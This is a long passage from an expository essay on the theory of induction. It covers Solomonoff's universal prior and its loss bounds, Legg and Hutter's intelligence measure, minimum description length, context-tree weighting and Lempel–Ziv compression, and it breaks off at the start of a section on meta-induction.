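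Something similar holds for a universal machine. Let K(ν) be the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of environment ν. The mixture is

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all environments ν in the class

The weight 2^(−K(ν)) is the *universal prior*. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, even though M uses only deterministic programs, because the random bits on the input tape supply any randomness an environment needs. The class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and environments whose probabilities sum to less than one. This wider class still contains every computable environment, and it also contains the mixture itself.

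Rathmanner and Hutter see the prior as combining two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and the prior gives every computable environment a positive weight. William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest theory, and the prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Rathmanner and Hutter find it striking that this second principle emerges from treating all programs of a given length as equally likely. Short programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them to that length with irrelevant bits. Among all 100-bit inputs, 2^90 start with a given 10-bit program, while 2^80 start with a given 20-bit program, which is 1,024 times fewer.

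They call this a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, which seems too strong, because they also show that indifference gives different answers depending on what one is indifferent between. For draws from an urn, indifference between the possible numbers of black balls leads to Laplace's rule, while indifference between sequences of colors keeps the probability of black at one half after any number of draws. Indifference between programs is a third choice. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) argue in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that it suits people who think some program generated their data, but it is still an assumption about the world.

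### Dominance and the bound on extra loss

The main guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption. Every term in the mixture is zero or more, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. For every string x and every computable environment μ,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This property is *dominance*. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about log loss:

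loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of μ on x + K(μ)

The regret of the universal mixture against any computable environment is therefore at most that environment's complexity in bits. If an environment takes 500 bits to describe, the mixture's total loss is at most 500 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the environment from the start. Over 1,000 symbols, that could be half a bit per symbol, enough to cancel most of the benefit of learning, but over a million symbols it is at most 0.0005 bits per symbol. Using M instead of ξ adds a constant number of bits to the bound. Normalizing the probabilities so that they sum to one can only reduce the loss, because it raises them.

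The inequality holds for each individual string, whether or not μ generated it. So μ can also be a rival's forecasting rule, in which case the bound limits how much the rival can outperform the mixture. Arbital's dialogue illustrates this by saying that the mixture contains an exact copy of the mathematician Terence Tao. If a program could reproduce his predictions, the mixture's total loss in bits would exceed his by at most the program's length, on any data.

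For short data, the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. If a program for Laplace's rule takes 200 bits, as assumed in the dialogue, the bound allows the universal mixture to lose up to 200 bits more than Laplace's rule on the 100 coin tosses of the earlier comparison. Always forecasting 50-50 would lose only 100 bits in total. The mixture wouldn't lose as much as the bound allows, because it also dominates the 50-50 forecast, which has a much shorter program. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would do well on 100 tosses.

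On long sequences, the universal mixture does better than Laplace's rule. On a run of n 1s, Laplace's rule loses log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits when n is a million and keeps growing with n. The universal mixture never loses more than the complexity of "all 1s", a small constant. This difference affects how the two methods treat general laws. However many black ravens someone has seen, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the hypothesis that all future ravens in an endless series will be black, because it gives each one a probability slightly below 1 of being black, and the product of these probabilities approaches zero. Rathmanner and Hutter show, without assuming that the observations are independent, that the universal mixture's probability for such a law approaches 1 if the law is true.

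### How many errors, and when

Log loss measures the cost of errors but not directly how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved a bound on that distance in 1978. Suppose the true probability of a 1 at some step is p and the rule says q. The expected extra log loss at that step is then at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 bits, or about 2.9 times the squared error. If μ really generates the data, the expected extra losses add up to at most K(μ), so

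the expected sum of (p − q)² over all steps ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, plus a constant

Rathmanner and Hutter give a figure twice as large because they also count the error in the probability of a 0. Without that doubling, the limit for a 500-bit environment is about 173, ignoring the constant. On average, at most about 17,300 forecasts can miss the true probability by 0.1 or more, however long the data run. The errors must shrink towards zero because the sum of their squares is finite.

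On a deterministic sequence, the mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Someone who always bets on the more probable symbol will therefore make at most 500 mistakes in total on a sequence whose shortest program has 500 bits. The sequence might be as obscure as every 74th binary digit of π.

The theorems don't establish when the errors will occur. For example, a sequence of one billion 1s followed by endless 0s has a short program, because the number one billion has a short description. But until the change, the data look exactly like an endless run of 1s, so the rule will almost certainly mispredict the first 0, however well it has done so far. The bound limits the number of such errors but allows them at any time, so it is of very little use to a person who must get one particular prediction right, perhaps after years of good ones.

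More precise results exist for particular sequences. After n 1s, the rule predicts a 0 with probability 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Round numbers have shorter descriptions than most others, so the rule has the odd property of giving a 0 a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers are more often significant in a structured world. They add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen, and averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks in probability.

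### Why its defenders call it universal

Lattimore and Hutter call the bias of Solomonoff induction universal because it favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any particular class of them. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point against the no-free-lunch theorems, arguing that a general learner has to assume some structure but not which kind.

The case for Solomonoff induction depends on how broad its model class is. The class includes Norton's chemistry and the actuary's mortality tables, insofar as programs can express them. It also includes stochastic environments, such as fair coin flips, because only their probabilities have to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think that any physical system now known to science is computable in this sense, and that the only clear exceptions are in abstract mathematics, with its infinite objects.

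A localist can reply that a specialist starts with knowledge that the universal rule lacks. Solomonoff's defenders agree, but they argue that this advantage is limited. Arbital's dialogue considers a human baby, whose brain is wired by instructions that evolved for life on Earth, and supposes that these instructions amount to a 75-megabyte program. The baby can then outpredict the universal mixture by at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, over its entire life. A webcam delivers about 4 billion bits per second, so the dialogue concludes that after one second the mixture would predict the vast majority of pixels at least as well as the baby.

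The bound doesn't fully support that conclusion. A specialist's advantage is finite, but it can last a long time. Most of a video is easy to predict, so the 600 million bits might run out slowly. At one bit per second, the baby would stay ahead for 19 years. The specialist's few remaining bits could also concern the events that matter most.

Solomonoff induction is "good in every structured world" in a precise but limited sense. In every computable environment, its extra loss per symbol goes to zero as the data grow, and its total extra loss is at most the length of the description that a specialist could have started with. That length depends on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute the mixture's predictions exactly.

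### Finite probability mass and program length

Dominance doesn't require a preference for simplicity. If a mixture gives environment μ any positive weight w, its regret against μ is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Even randomly assigned positive weights would give a finite bound for every computable environment. This raises the question of why shorter programs should get more weight.

Arbital's dialogue offers what looks like a proof of Occam's razor from the arithmetic of probability alone, with hardly any mention of programs. Infinitely many hypotheses must share a total probability of 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent or more, at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more, and so on. If the hypotheses are ranked by any measure of complexity that puts only finitely many at each level, then every hypothesis beyond some level must have a probability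 below 1 percent, and every hypothesis beyond some higher level must have a probability below one in a million. In the limit, complex hypotheses have to get less weight than simple ones, whatever prior one chooses.

But the argument works for any measure of complexity, as one of the speakers in the dialogue objects. It would work even if people measured complexity by counting wheels and gears. It also doesn't determine how to weigh the hypotheses that anyone is likely to compare. A prior could put 90 percent of its weight on programs between 1,000 and 2,000 bits long and almost none on shorter ones, so long as the weights eventually fell. The argument shows that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in the long run, but not what simplicity is or how quickly the weights should fall.

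The claim that program length is the right measure needs other support. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* starts from the complaint that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it" is a very short explanation of anything. It is short in English only because the listener already knows what a witch is. A program that simulated an angry, scheming mind would be far longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, although the equations take much longer to explain to a person. The witch explanation also does not shorten the data, since after blaming her for the sequence 0101010101, one still has to write out the sequence.

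He also argues that the prior should halve with each extra bit. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed it to land in that sequence fits the data 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin, but takes six more bits to describe. If those six bits lowered its prior by less than a factor of 64, people would sooner or later conclude that every fair coin is fixed. With a penalty factor of only 1.5 per bit, the "fixed" hypothesis would gain a factor of about 3 trillion over 100 tosses. A penalty factor above 2 would be coherent but would weaken the guarantees. Weights of 4^(−K(μ)) would raise the bound for a 500-bit environment from 500 bits to 1,000.

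In a related argument, Rathmanner and Hutter state that any other reasonable prior gives about the same bounds as the universal prior or weaker ones. This is because a program that computes a prior's weights can also be used to encode hypotheses, with a hypothesis of weight w taking about log₂(1/w) bits. The hypothesis's shortest description can't be much longer than that, so the universal prior gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any computable prior gives it. Weighting hypotheses by program length is therefore a safe choice, because it can lose only a bounded number of bits compared with any computable alternative, but this isn't evidence that short programs are more often true.

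Measuring simplicity by program length can also settle some disputes that "prefer the simple" leaves open. According to the dialogue, people once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because it enormously increased the number of stars. This objection fails if simplicity is measured by program length, because a program that already describes stars grows very little when it produces more of them, while a new kind of glowing mist would need new code. Counting objects would instead favor the mist, and the argument from finite probability gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

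### Scoring agents across all environments

The same prior can score agents, which choose actions as well as making predictions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. No environment can pay out more than 1 in total. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, its score is

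Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

Legg and Hutter can't weight the environments equally because there are infinitely many. They choose the universal prior because they regard the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

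IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and fails in the rest. A very simple learner would score higher by recording which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeating it, because many environments have some regularity of that kind. This learner would fail to learn the pattern in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. A version that remembers the last two rounds would learn it, much as separate counts let Laplace's rule learn an alternating string. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that combines the universal prior with unlimited planning, gets the highest possible score.

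Dominance bounds a predictor's error in each environment separately, whereas Υ is an average, so an agent can score high while failing badly in a particular environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. This objection is stronger against the score than it would be against dominance, because a predictor's bound holds for data from any computable source, while an average means little to someone who doubts the weights. Υ is also a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*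 (2011) points out.

### Free lunches under the universal prior

The no-free-lunch theorems are also about averages, and Lattimore and Hutter show what happens to them in classification when the universal prior replaces the uniform one. Their examples are all the n-bit strings, each with a true label of 0 or 1, and the learner sees all but a fixed number k of the labels. Every learner's expected error on the hidden labels is 1/2 under the uniform prior, but for large enough n, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 under the universal prior.

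The proof relies on one simple labelling. Suppose that k is 2 and that all the visible labels are 1. The hidden labels could be 1 and 1, or any of three other pairs. "Label everything 1" is a short program, so its weight is at least some fixed δ for every n. A program for any of the other three pairs must specify where the 0s are, so the weight of each pair shrinks towards zero as n grows. The learner therefore guesses 1 for the hidden examples. If the visible labels are not all 1, it either always guesses 0 or always guesses 1. One of these two options is right at least half the time on average over the remaining problems, because each is right exactly where the other is wrong. The expected error is then at most (1 − δ)/2 plus the shrinking weight of the other three pairs, which is less than 1/2 once n is large enough.

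Lattimore and Hutter rightly call their result "extremely weak". They prove an advantage using a single constant labelling, for a learner that has already seen nearly everything, and don't show that the advantage is large. They also doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under this prior if the training examples were badly chosen. Most of their paper therefore concerns a different algorithm, which performs well on all structured problems when the training data are good. They prove that choosing the data at random helps.

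They add that a non-uniform prior doesn't guarantee a free lunch, because some non-uniform priors are symmetrical in a way that still makes every algorithm equally good. In search, an optimiser looks for the highest value of an unknown function by testing points one at a time, as a chemist might test mixtures for a drug. Everitt and colleagues report that all optimisers are equal on every measure of performance exactly when the prior gives the same probability to any two functions whose values are rearrangements of each other. Suppose that one of a million points has the value 1, the others have the value 0, and the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere. This prior is extremely far from uniform over all functions, and each function it allows is easy to describe. Yet every search order needs about 500,000 tests on average to find the 1, because finding a 0 doesn't show which of the untested points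 is more likely to have it.

The universal prior breaks the symmetry because it gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. A function with its 1 at the first point has a description of constant length, while for at least one other position the description needs nearly log₂ of the number of points, or about 20 bits for a million points. An optimiser therefore benefits from testing the easily described points early. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimisers find the maximum sooner than others once the search space is large enough.

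The gain is limited because the universal prior dominates the needle-in-a-haystack prior, which means it gives every function at least a fixed fraction c of the probability that the needle prior gives it. The expected number of tests under the universal prior is therefore at least c times the number under the needle prior, which is (N + 1)/2 for N points. This holds for every strategy, even an uncomputable one, so the expected time grows in proportion to the size of the space. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, since the constant may be very small. In their similar bound for computable optimisers, a 100-bit optimiser has a constant of the order of 2^(−100), so the theorem allows very large differences in practice.

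Prediction is much easier on the same functions. A predictor that reads the million values in order sees a single 1 among 0s, and about 20 bits plus a constant are enough to describe the whole list. By dominance, the universal mixture's total log loss is at most that many bits plus another constant. A searcher with no information about where the 1 is still has to test half the points on average. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a function with a short description can still be hard to optimise, even though a sequence with a short description is easy to predict.

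## Compression-based induction and the price of generality

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but engineers have long used rules that offer the same kind of guarantee for smaller classes of models. Most of these rules come from data compression, where a program has to shorten files without knowing in advance what is in them. The guarantee limits how many more bits a rule can use than any model in the class. Because a computer can handle these smaller classes, we can also calculate how many extra bits generality requires.

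### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

A code gives every possible message its own string of bits. The code must be prefix-free, like the programs in Solomonoff's sum, so that a receiver can tell where each codeword ends. By Kraft's inequality, if message x has a codeword of L(x) bits, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all messages is at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix-free code has those lengths. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Choosing a code therefore means choosing probabilities, with short codewords for the messages one expects.

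Turning probabilities into a code creates a rounding problem. A symbol with a probability of 0.99 should take only 0.0145 bits, but no codeword is shorter than 1 bit. Arithmetic coding, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) describe in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, solves this by encoding the whole string at once. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol, it divides the current interval in proportion to the rule's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the symbols that occurred, which is the probability of the string. The encoder then sends a binary fraction that identifies a smaller interval inside the final one.

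Suppose a rule always gives 1 a probability of 3/4, and the string is 110. If 0 gets the lower part of each interval, the first 1 leaves the interval from 0.25 to 1, the second leaves 0.4375 to 1, and the 0 leaves 0.4375 to 0.578. The width is 9/64, so the total log loss is 2.83 bits. The codeword 0111 stands for the interval from 0.4375 to 0.5, which fits inside. A decoder that runs the same rule can reconstruct the intervals and recover the string. The codeword is one bit longer than the string here, but the overhead above the log loss is always less than 2 bits, however long the string is.

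A compressor also yields an inference rule. Each string of a certain length gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its compressed length. The rule predicts the next symbol by comparing the total weight of the strings that continue the data with a 1 to the total weight of those that continue it with a 0. Compression and prediction are equivalent only under log loss, so compressed size doesn't determine how many wrong guesses a forecaster would make.

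### The minimum description length principle

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing between explanations by how well they compress the data. His *minimum description length* (MDL) principle began as a two-part code. One part describes a hypothesis H, and the other describes the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(D | H) is simply the total log loss of H on the data. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits. A polynomial of moderate degree usually gives the shortest total, and it tends to predict new points better than the other two.

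The description of H should be only as precise as the data can support. A million coin tosses determine the coin's bias to within about one part in a thousand, since the uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n. The description therefore needs to distinguish only about a thousand biases, which takes 10 bits. In general, each parameter needs about log₂ √n bits, or half of log₂ n.

The weak point of the two-part code is that it depends on the language chosen to describe the hypotheses. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid avoided this problem in 1984. In their sequential, or *prequential*, version, a model predicts each symbol using parameters fitted only to the earlier symbols, and its score is its total log loss. The parameters don't have to be described, because a decoder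 can fit them to the same earlier symbols. A model with too many parameters scores badly because it makes bad forecasts while the data are still scarce. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, compare this to cross-validation in which the testing always runs forward in time.

Another solution is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. For two coin tosses, each rule is compared with the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight, under which 00 and 11 each have probability 1, and 01 and 10 each have probability 1/4. These add up to 2.5, so they can't serve as forecasts. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.4 for 00 and 11 and 0.1 for 01 and 10, which is a proper rule with a regret of log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, on every string. No other rule can guarantee less, because raising the probability of one string means lowering that of another. Laplace's rule has a regret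 of 1.58 bits on 00 and 0.58 bits on 01. Yuri Shtarkov published the general construction in 1987, and Rissanen later treated it as the purest form of MDL.

The logarithm of the total, here 1.32 bits, measures how flexible a class is, which can differ between classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald reports an experiment with two laws from psychology that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels, y = ax^b and y = a ln(x + b), each with some random noise. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from the logarithmic law and fitted both laws to them. The power law fitted better in 67 percent of trials. MDL corrects for this by adding more bits to the power law's description length than to the logarithmic law's.

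MDL's defenders reject the criticism that it rests on a naive belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen thought that statisticians shouldn't pretend that some distribution in their model had generated the data, because the task is only "to learn useful properties from the data". Grünwald describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, and "a strategy cannot be true or false". Suppose the real relation is y = e^x plus noise and the available models are all polynomials, so none of them is true. MDL selects a polynomial of low degree when there are few points and raises the degree as more arrive, and with high probability the selected curves converge on e^x. MDL is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best model in a class that the user has named.

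### What generality costs

For a smooth class with k adjustable parameters, the promise has a simple form. Grünwald and Roos give it as

loss of the general rule ≤ loss of the best member in hindsight + (k/2) × log₂ n + a constant

This holds for the standard statistical families, provided the best-fitting parameters don't drift towards the edge of their range. The two-part, prequential and worst-case versions all have the same leading term, although the prequential guarantee holds only on average. Two-part codes are slightly longer, by about 1 bit for one parameter and 2.4 bits for eight, according to the formula in *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (2011).

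Rissanen also proved that cleverer rules can't avoid this extra loss. As *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) states the theorem, for any rule and any small positive ε, the expected extra loss is at least ((k − ε)/2) × log₂ n for all parameter values outside a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The loss comes from not knowing the parameters, so it applies even to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's mixture can do better on a coin with a bias of exactly 1/2 or 9/10, because these numbers have short descriptions, but such exceptions have zero total volume.

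If the probability of a 1 in a binary source depends on the last three symbols, the source has eight parameters, one for each combination of those symbols. The general rule then loses 4 × log₂ n bits more than a forecaster who knows the eight probabilities, which is about 80 bits on a million symbols and about 27 on a hundred. If the source has an entropy of 0.8 bits per symbol, the forecaster will lose about 800,000 bits on the long sequence and the general rule about 800,080. On the short sequence they will lose about 80 and 107, so the general rule would do worse than always forecasting 50-50, which loses 100.

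These figures leave out the constant, which matters most when there is little data. The formula for average loss in *Universal Compression of a Mixture of Parametric Sources with Side Information* (2014) gives a constant of about −0.4 bits for a coin, so (1/2) × log₂ n is a good estimate after a hundred tosses. With eight parameters, the constant could be several bits.

The formula also shows that tuned rules are most useful when data are scarce compared with the number of parameters, as in Gigerenzer and Brighton's contests between take-the-best and regression. A tuned rule saves only 80 bits in a million symbols even if its eight probabilities are exactly right. If they are slightly wrong, it eventually does worse than the general rule, just as a rule tuned to the wrong bias does on coin tosses. Assigning a probability of 0.44 when the true value is 0.5 adds about 0.01 bits per symbol.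 A tuned rule with errors of that size falls behind after about 4,900 symbols, and one that loses 0.1 bits per symbol falls behind after about 335.

Someone with a tuned rule can also mix it with the general one. If each gets half the weight, dominance ensures that the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than whichever rule turns out better. Someone 90 percent sure of the tuned rule can give it a weight of 0.9, and the mixture then loses at most 0.15 bits more than the tuned rule if that rule is better, and at most 3.3 bits more than the general rule if it is not. Rissanen's theorem allows this because the source the tuned rule is designed for is a single point in the class. Using the tuned rule alone saves very few bits compared with the mixture, so the best reason to do so is usually that it takes less computation.

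### Context-tree weighting

The overhead rises in proportion to k, so larger classes need more data. A rule that keeps separate counts for every combination of the last 20 symbols has more than a million parameters, so it would learn very little from a million symbols. A rule that remembers only one symbol has few parameters but can't learn 100100100…. *Context-tree weighting* removes the need to choose a memory length in advance. Willems and colleagues published it in 1995, and *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) still builds its estimates on it.

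The model class consists of *tree sources*, in which the number of past symbols that affect the next one depends on what those past symbols are. In Willems and colleagues' example, if the last symbol was a 1, the next is a 1 with probability 0.1. If the last symbol was a 0, the probability also depends on the symbol before it, and is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. This source has a memory of two symbols but only three parameters. One can draw such a source as a tree that branches on the last symbol, then where needed on the one before, and so on, with a probability at the end of each branch.

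The method draws the full tree down to some maximum depth D. Each node stands for a context, meaning a particular run of most recent symbols, and keeps a count of the 0s and 1s that have followed it. From these counts it computes the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate*, which gives the next symbol a probability of

(ones + 1/2) / (trials + 1)

of being a 1. This is Laplace's rule with half as much added to each count, so it learns faster from lopsided data. After four 1s, it gives another 1 a probability of 0.9, compared with 5/6 for Laplace's rule. Willems and colleagues prove that its regret against the best fixed probability is at most (1/2) × log₂ n + 1 bits on every string. Laplace's rule has no bound of this form. On a run of a million 1s it loses about 20 bits, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate loses about 11.

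Every node above the maximum depth allows two possibilities. Either the tree stops there, and one probability covers everything that follows the context, or it splits, and one more symbol of the past matters. The method gives each possibility half the weight:

P(node) = 1/2 × (the node's own estimate) + 1/2 × P(branch for 0) × P(branch for 1)

Here P is the probability of all the symbols that followed the context. Nodes at the maximum depth can't split, so they use their own estimate. The value at the root is the probability the method gives the whole string.

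For example, suppose the maximum depth is 1, the data are 10101010, and the symbol before them was a 0.

- If the tree stops at the root, one estimate has to cover four 1s and four 0s. Multiplying its eight successive probabilities gives 0.00107, a loss of 9.9 bits.
- If the tree splits, the four symbols that follow a 0 are all 1s. Their probability is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 0.273. The four symbols that follow a 1 are all 0s, which also have a probability of 0.273. The product is 0.0748, a loss of 3.7 bits.
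- Mixing the two half and half gives 0.0379, a loss of 4.7 bits.

The method therefore loses about 1 bit more than a rule that used the last symbol from the start. Stopping now has a weight of 0.00107/(0.00107 + 0.0748), or about 1.4 percent, and splitting has the rest. The last symbol was a 0, so the split tree gives a 1 a probability of 0.9, while the root's own estimate gives it 0.5. The combined forecast is 0.894. Deeper trees work the same way, and *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (2012) writes the general forecast as a weighted sum of the estimates at the nodes.

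On very short strings, mixing can increase the total loss. Willems and colleagues give the example of the string 0110100, with a maximum depth of 3 and 010 as the preceding symbols. The method assigns this string a probability of 95/32,768, a loss of 8.4 bits on seven symbols. But if the alternating string continues to a hundred symbols, the method loses only 8.3 bits in total, compared with 103 for Laplace's rule.

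Their main theorem limits the total cost for every string, without assuming that a tree source produced it. For a tree with m end points and a string of at least m symbols, the compressed file exceeds that tree's own log loss, with the best probabilities chosen in hindsight, by less than

tree cost + m × ((1/2) × log₂(n/m) + 1) + 2 bits

The 2 bits come from arithmetic coding, and the middle term comes from learning m probabilities. The tree term is 1 bit for each node where the method could either stop or split, for a total of at most 2m − 1 bits. Trees with fewer branches therefore start with more weight.

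For the source with eight parameters and a maximum depth of 3, the total on a million symbols is 7 + 75.7 + 2, or about 85 bits, which is close to the 80 bits of Rissanen's formula. On a hundred symbols the total is about 32 bits. Raising the maximum depth to 8 increases the number of possible trees from 26 to about 2^150, but the total for this source rises by only 8 bits, one for each end point that could now have split further. The computer updates nine nodes per symbol, one for each depth from 0 to 8, instead of examining every tree separately, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the data.

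Context-tree weighting is perhaps the best practical evidence against the idea that a general rule must divide its resources thinly among tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues assumed that a system divides its resources equally among its tasks. Context-tree weighting instead gives simple trees much more initial probability and shares its counts between all the trees, so the simple ones lose almost nothing when it adds an enormous number of others.

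### Lempel–Ziv coding and unlimited memory

In 1977, Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced a compression method that doesn't estimate probabilities. Their encoder finds the longest earlier passage that matches the upcoming symbols and sends a pointer with its distance back and its length. The file compressor gzip uses a version of this method.

In the slides *Waiting and Weighting*, Willems connects such methods to a theorem about waiting times that Mark Kac proved in 1947. If a source is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, and its long-run frequencies match its probabilities, then a passage with probability P recurs every 1/P positions on average. Stating the distance to its last occurrence takes roughly log₂(1/P) bits, about as many as the ideal code would use for a source with known probabilities. Common passages recur sooner, so their pointers are shorter.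 In another set of slides, *BWT and CTW*, Willems credits Aaron Wyner and Ziv with proving in 1994 that, as the data and the search window grow, the 1977 method's number of bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy rate, the lowest average that any code could achieve.

The method is universal for a much larger class than tree sources of limited depth, since a stationary source can have a memory of any length. But its guarantee is weaker, because it describes only what happens in the limit, not how many extra bits a file of a given size will need. Context-tree weighting also has a version without a maximum depth, which Willems and colleagues say reaches the entropy of the same sources. Sources that change over time need other rules, such as the one in *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012), which handles coins whose bias jumps at unknown moments.

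### How these rules differ from Solomonoff induction

Grünwald describes practical MDL as a scaled-down version of Solomonoff's approach. It uses a more limited language, in which a computer can always find the shortest description.

The drawback is that some regular sequences will look random. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses in ordinary statistical tests. If they keep doing so, context-tree weighting will lose about a million bits on the first million digits, while Solomonoff induction will lose no more than the length of a short program plus a constant. But on any sequence of a million symbols, context-tree weighting loses at most about 12 bits more than a constant 50-50 forecast.

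The designers of the practical rules also don't claim to have found the right prior. Willems and colleagues chose the half-and-half weights for convenience and show how to change them. One alternative gives every tree the same weight. With a maximum depth of 8, every tree would then take about 150 bits to describe, which is far more than simple trees take under the half-and-half weights but less than the 255 bits the full tree takes. Grünwald and Roos call such weights a *luckiness function*. A user can give extra weight to models with few variables without believing that few variables matter. The user may only hope that such a model will predict well enough for now, and will need more data if it doesn't.

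This makes the claims for MDL more modest than those Rathmanner and Hutter make for the universal prior, and easier to defend. Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by noting that the worst-case criterion fixes the code once the user has chosen a class, but the user still has to choose the class. The localist is right to call that choice an assumption about the subject, though it can be a very weak one. For context-tree weighting, it is enough to assume that the recent past matters, without knowing how much of it does.

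### When no model in the class is good

If every member of the class predicts badly, the general rule will too, and the guarantee will still hold. For example, suppose context-tree weighting with a maximum depth of 3 is run on the sequence 000010000100001…. After three 0s, the next symbol is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the rule can't tell which from the last three symbols. It loses about 2 bits in every five symbols, or 400,000 bits in a million. With a maximum depth of 4, it would lose at most about 56 bits in total. Low regret is therefore no evidence that a rule has found the structure in its data. A user can find out whether it has missed some only by trying a larger class, which adds little to the total loss if the class is built like this one.

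MDL can fail in a stranger way when every model is wrong but some are useful. Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and John Langford found cases in 2007 where MDL, given an infinite list of models, keeps selecting a poor one however much data arrives, even though a better one is on the list. Bayesian inference can fail in the same way. The 2007 cases were artificial, but Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. With a finite list, MDL eventually finds the best model, but it may select very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Rianne de Heide found the problem in some real data sets as well.

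This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which limit the total log loss of the combined forecasts on the data so far. They don't guarantee that the single model MDL picks from the list will predict new data well. That guarantee depends on the true distribution being on the list, in which case any given rival has at most about one chance in a million of encoding the data 20 bits more briefly than the true distribution does. If all the models are wrong, no such limit applies to the best of them, and a worse model can repeatedly encode the data so far in fewer bits.

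Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly by raising each model's probability for the data to a power η, usually below 1, before comparing the models. With η = 1/2, a lead of 20 bits counts as only 10. A small enough η restores the protection. The right value depends on how the models are wrong, and standard MDL and Bayesian methods can't estimate it from the data, so Grünwald designed the Safe Bayesian algorithm to do so.

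## Meta-induction, or choosing rules by their past success

Context-tree weighting does nearly as well as the best member of a class of probability models. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks a guarantee of this kind can answer David Hume's problem of induction, if the class consists of the forecasting methods people can actually consult. Hume argued that nobody can show, without circularity, that past patterns will continue. Anyone who says induction will work because it has worked before is already using induction. A believer in counter-induction, who expects patterns to break, could argue just as circularly that his method will succeed because it has always failed. Schurz concedes Hume's point about reliability in *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), a talk abstract from UC Irvine. He claims only that a certain strategy is optimal, meaning it does about as well as the best available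 method in every possible world.

Hans Reichenbach tried a similar defence in the 1930s. His method estimated the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. He reasoned that this method will find the long-run frequency if one exists, and that no method can succeed if none exists. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that the second claim is false. For example, a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on has no long-run frequency, because the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but a short program can predict it perfectly. A clairvoyant, if one existed, could even predict a sequence with no pattern. Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice the clairvoyant's record and come to trust her, but he never made this precise.

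Schurz does so by separating two levels of induction. *Object-induction* extrapolates from past patterns in events, while *meta-induction* extrapolates from the past success of prediction methods. A meta-inductivist needs to know the methods' forecasts and track records, but not how they work.

### Exponential weights

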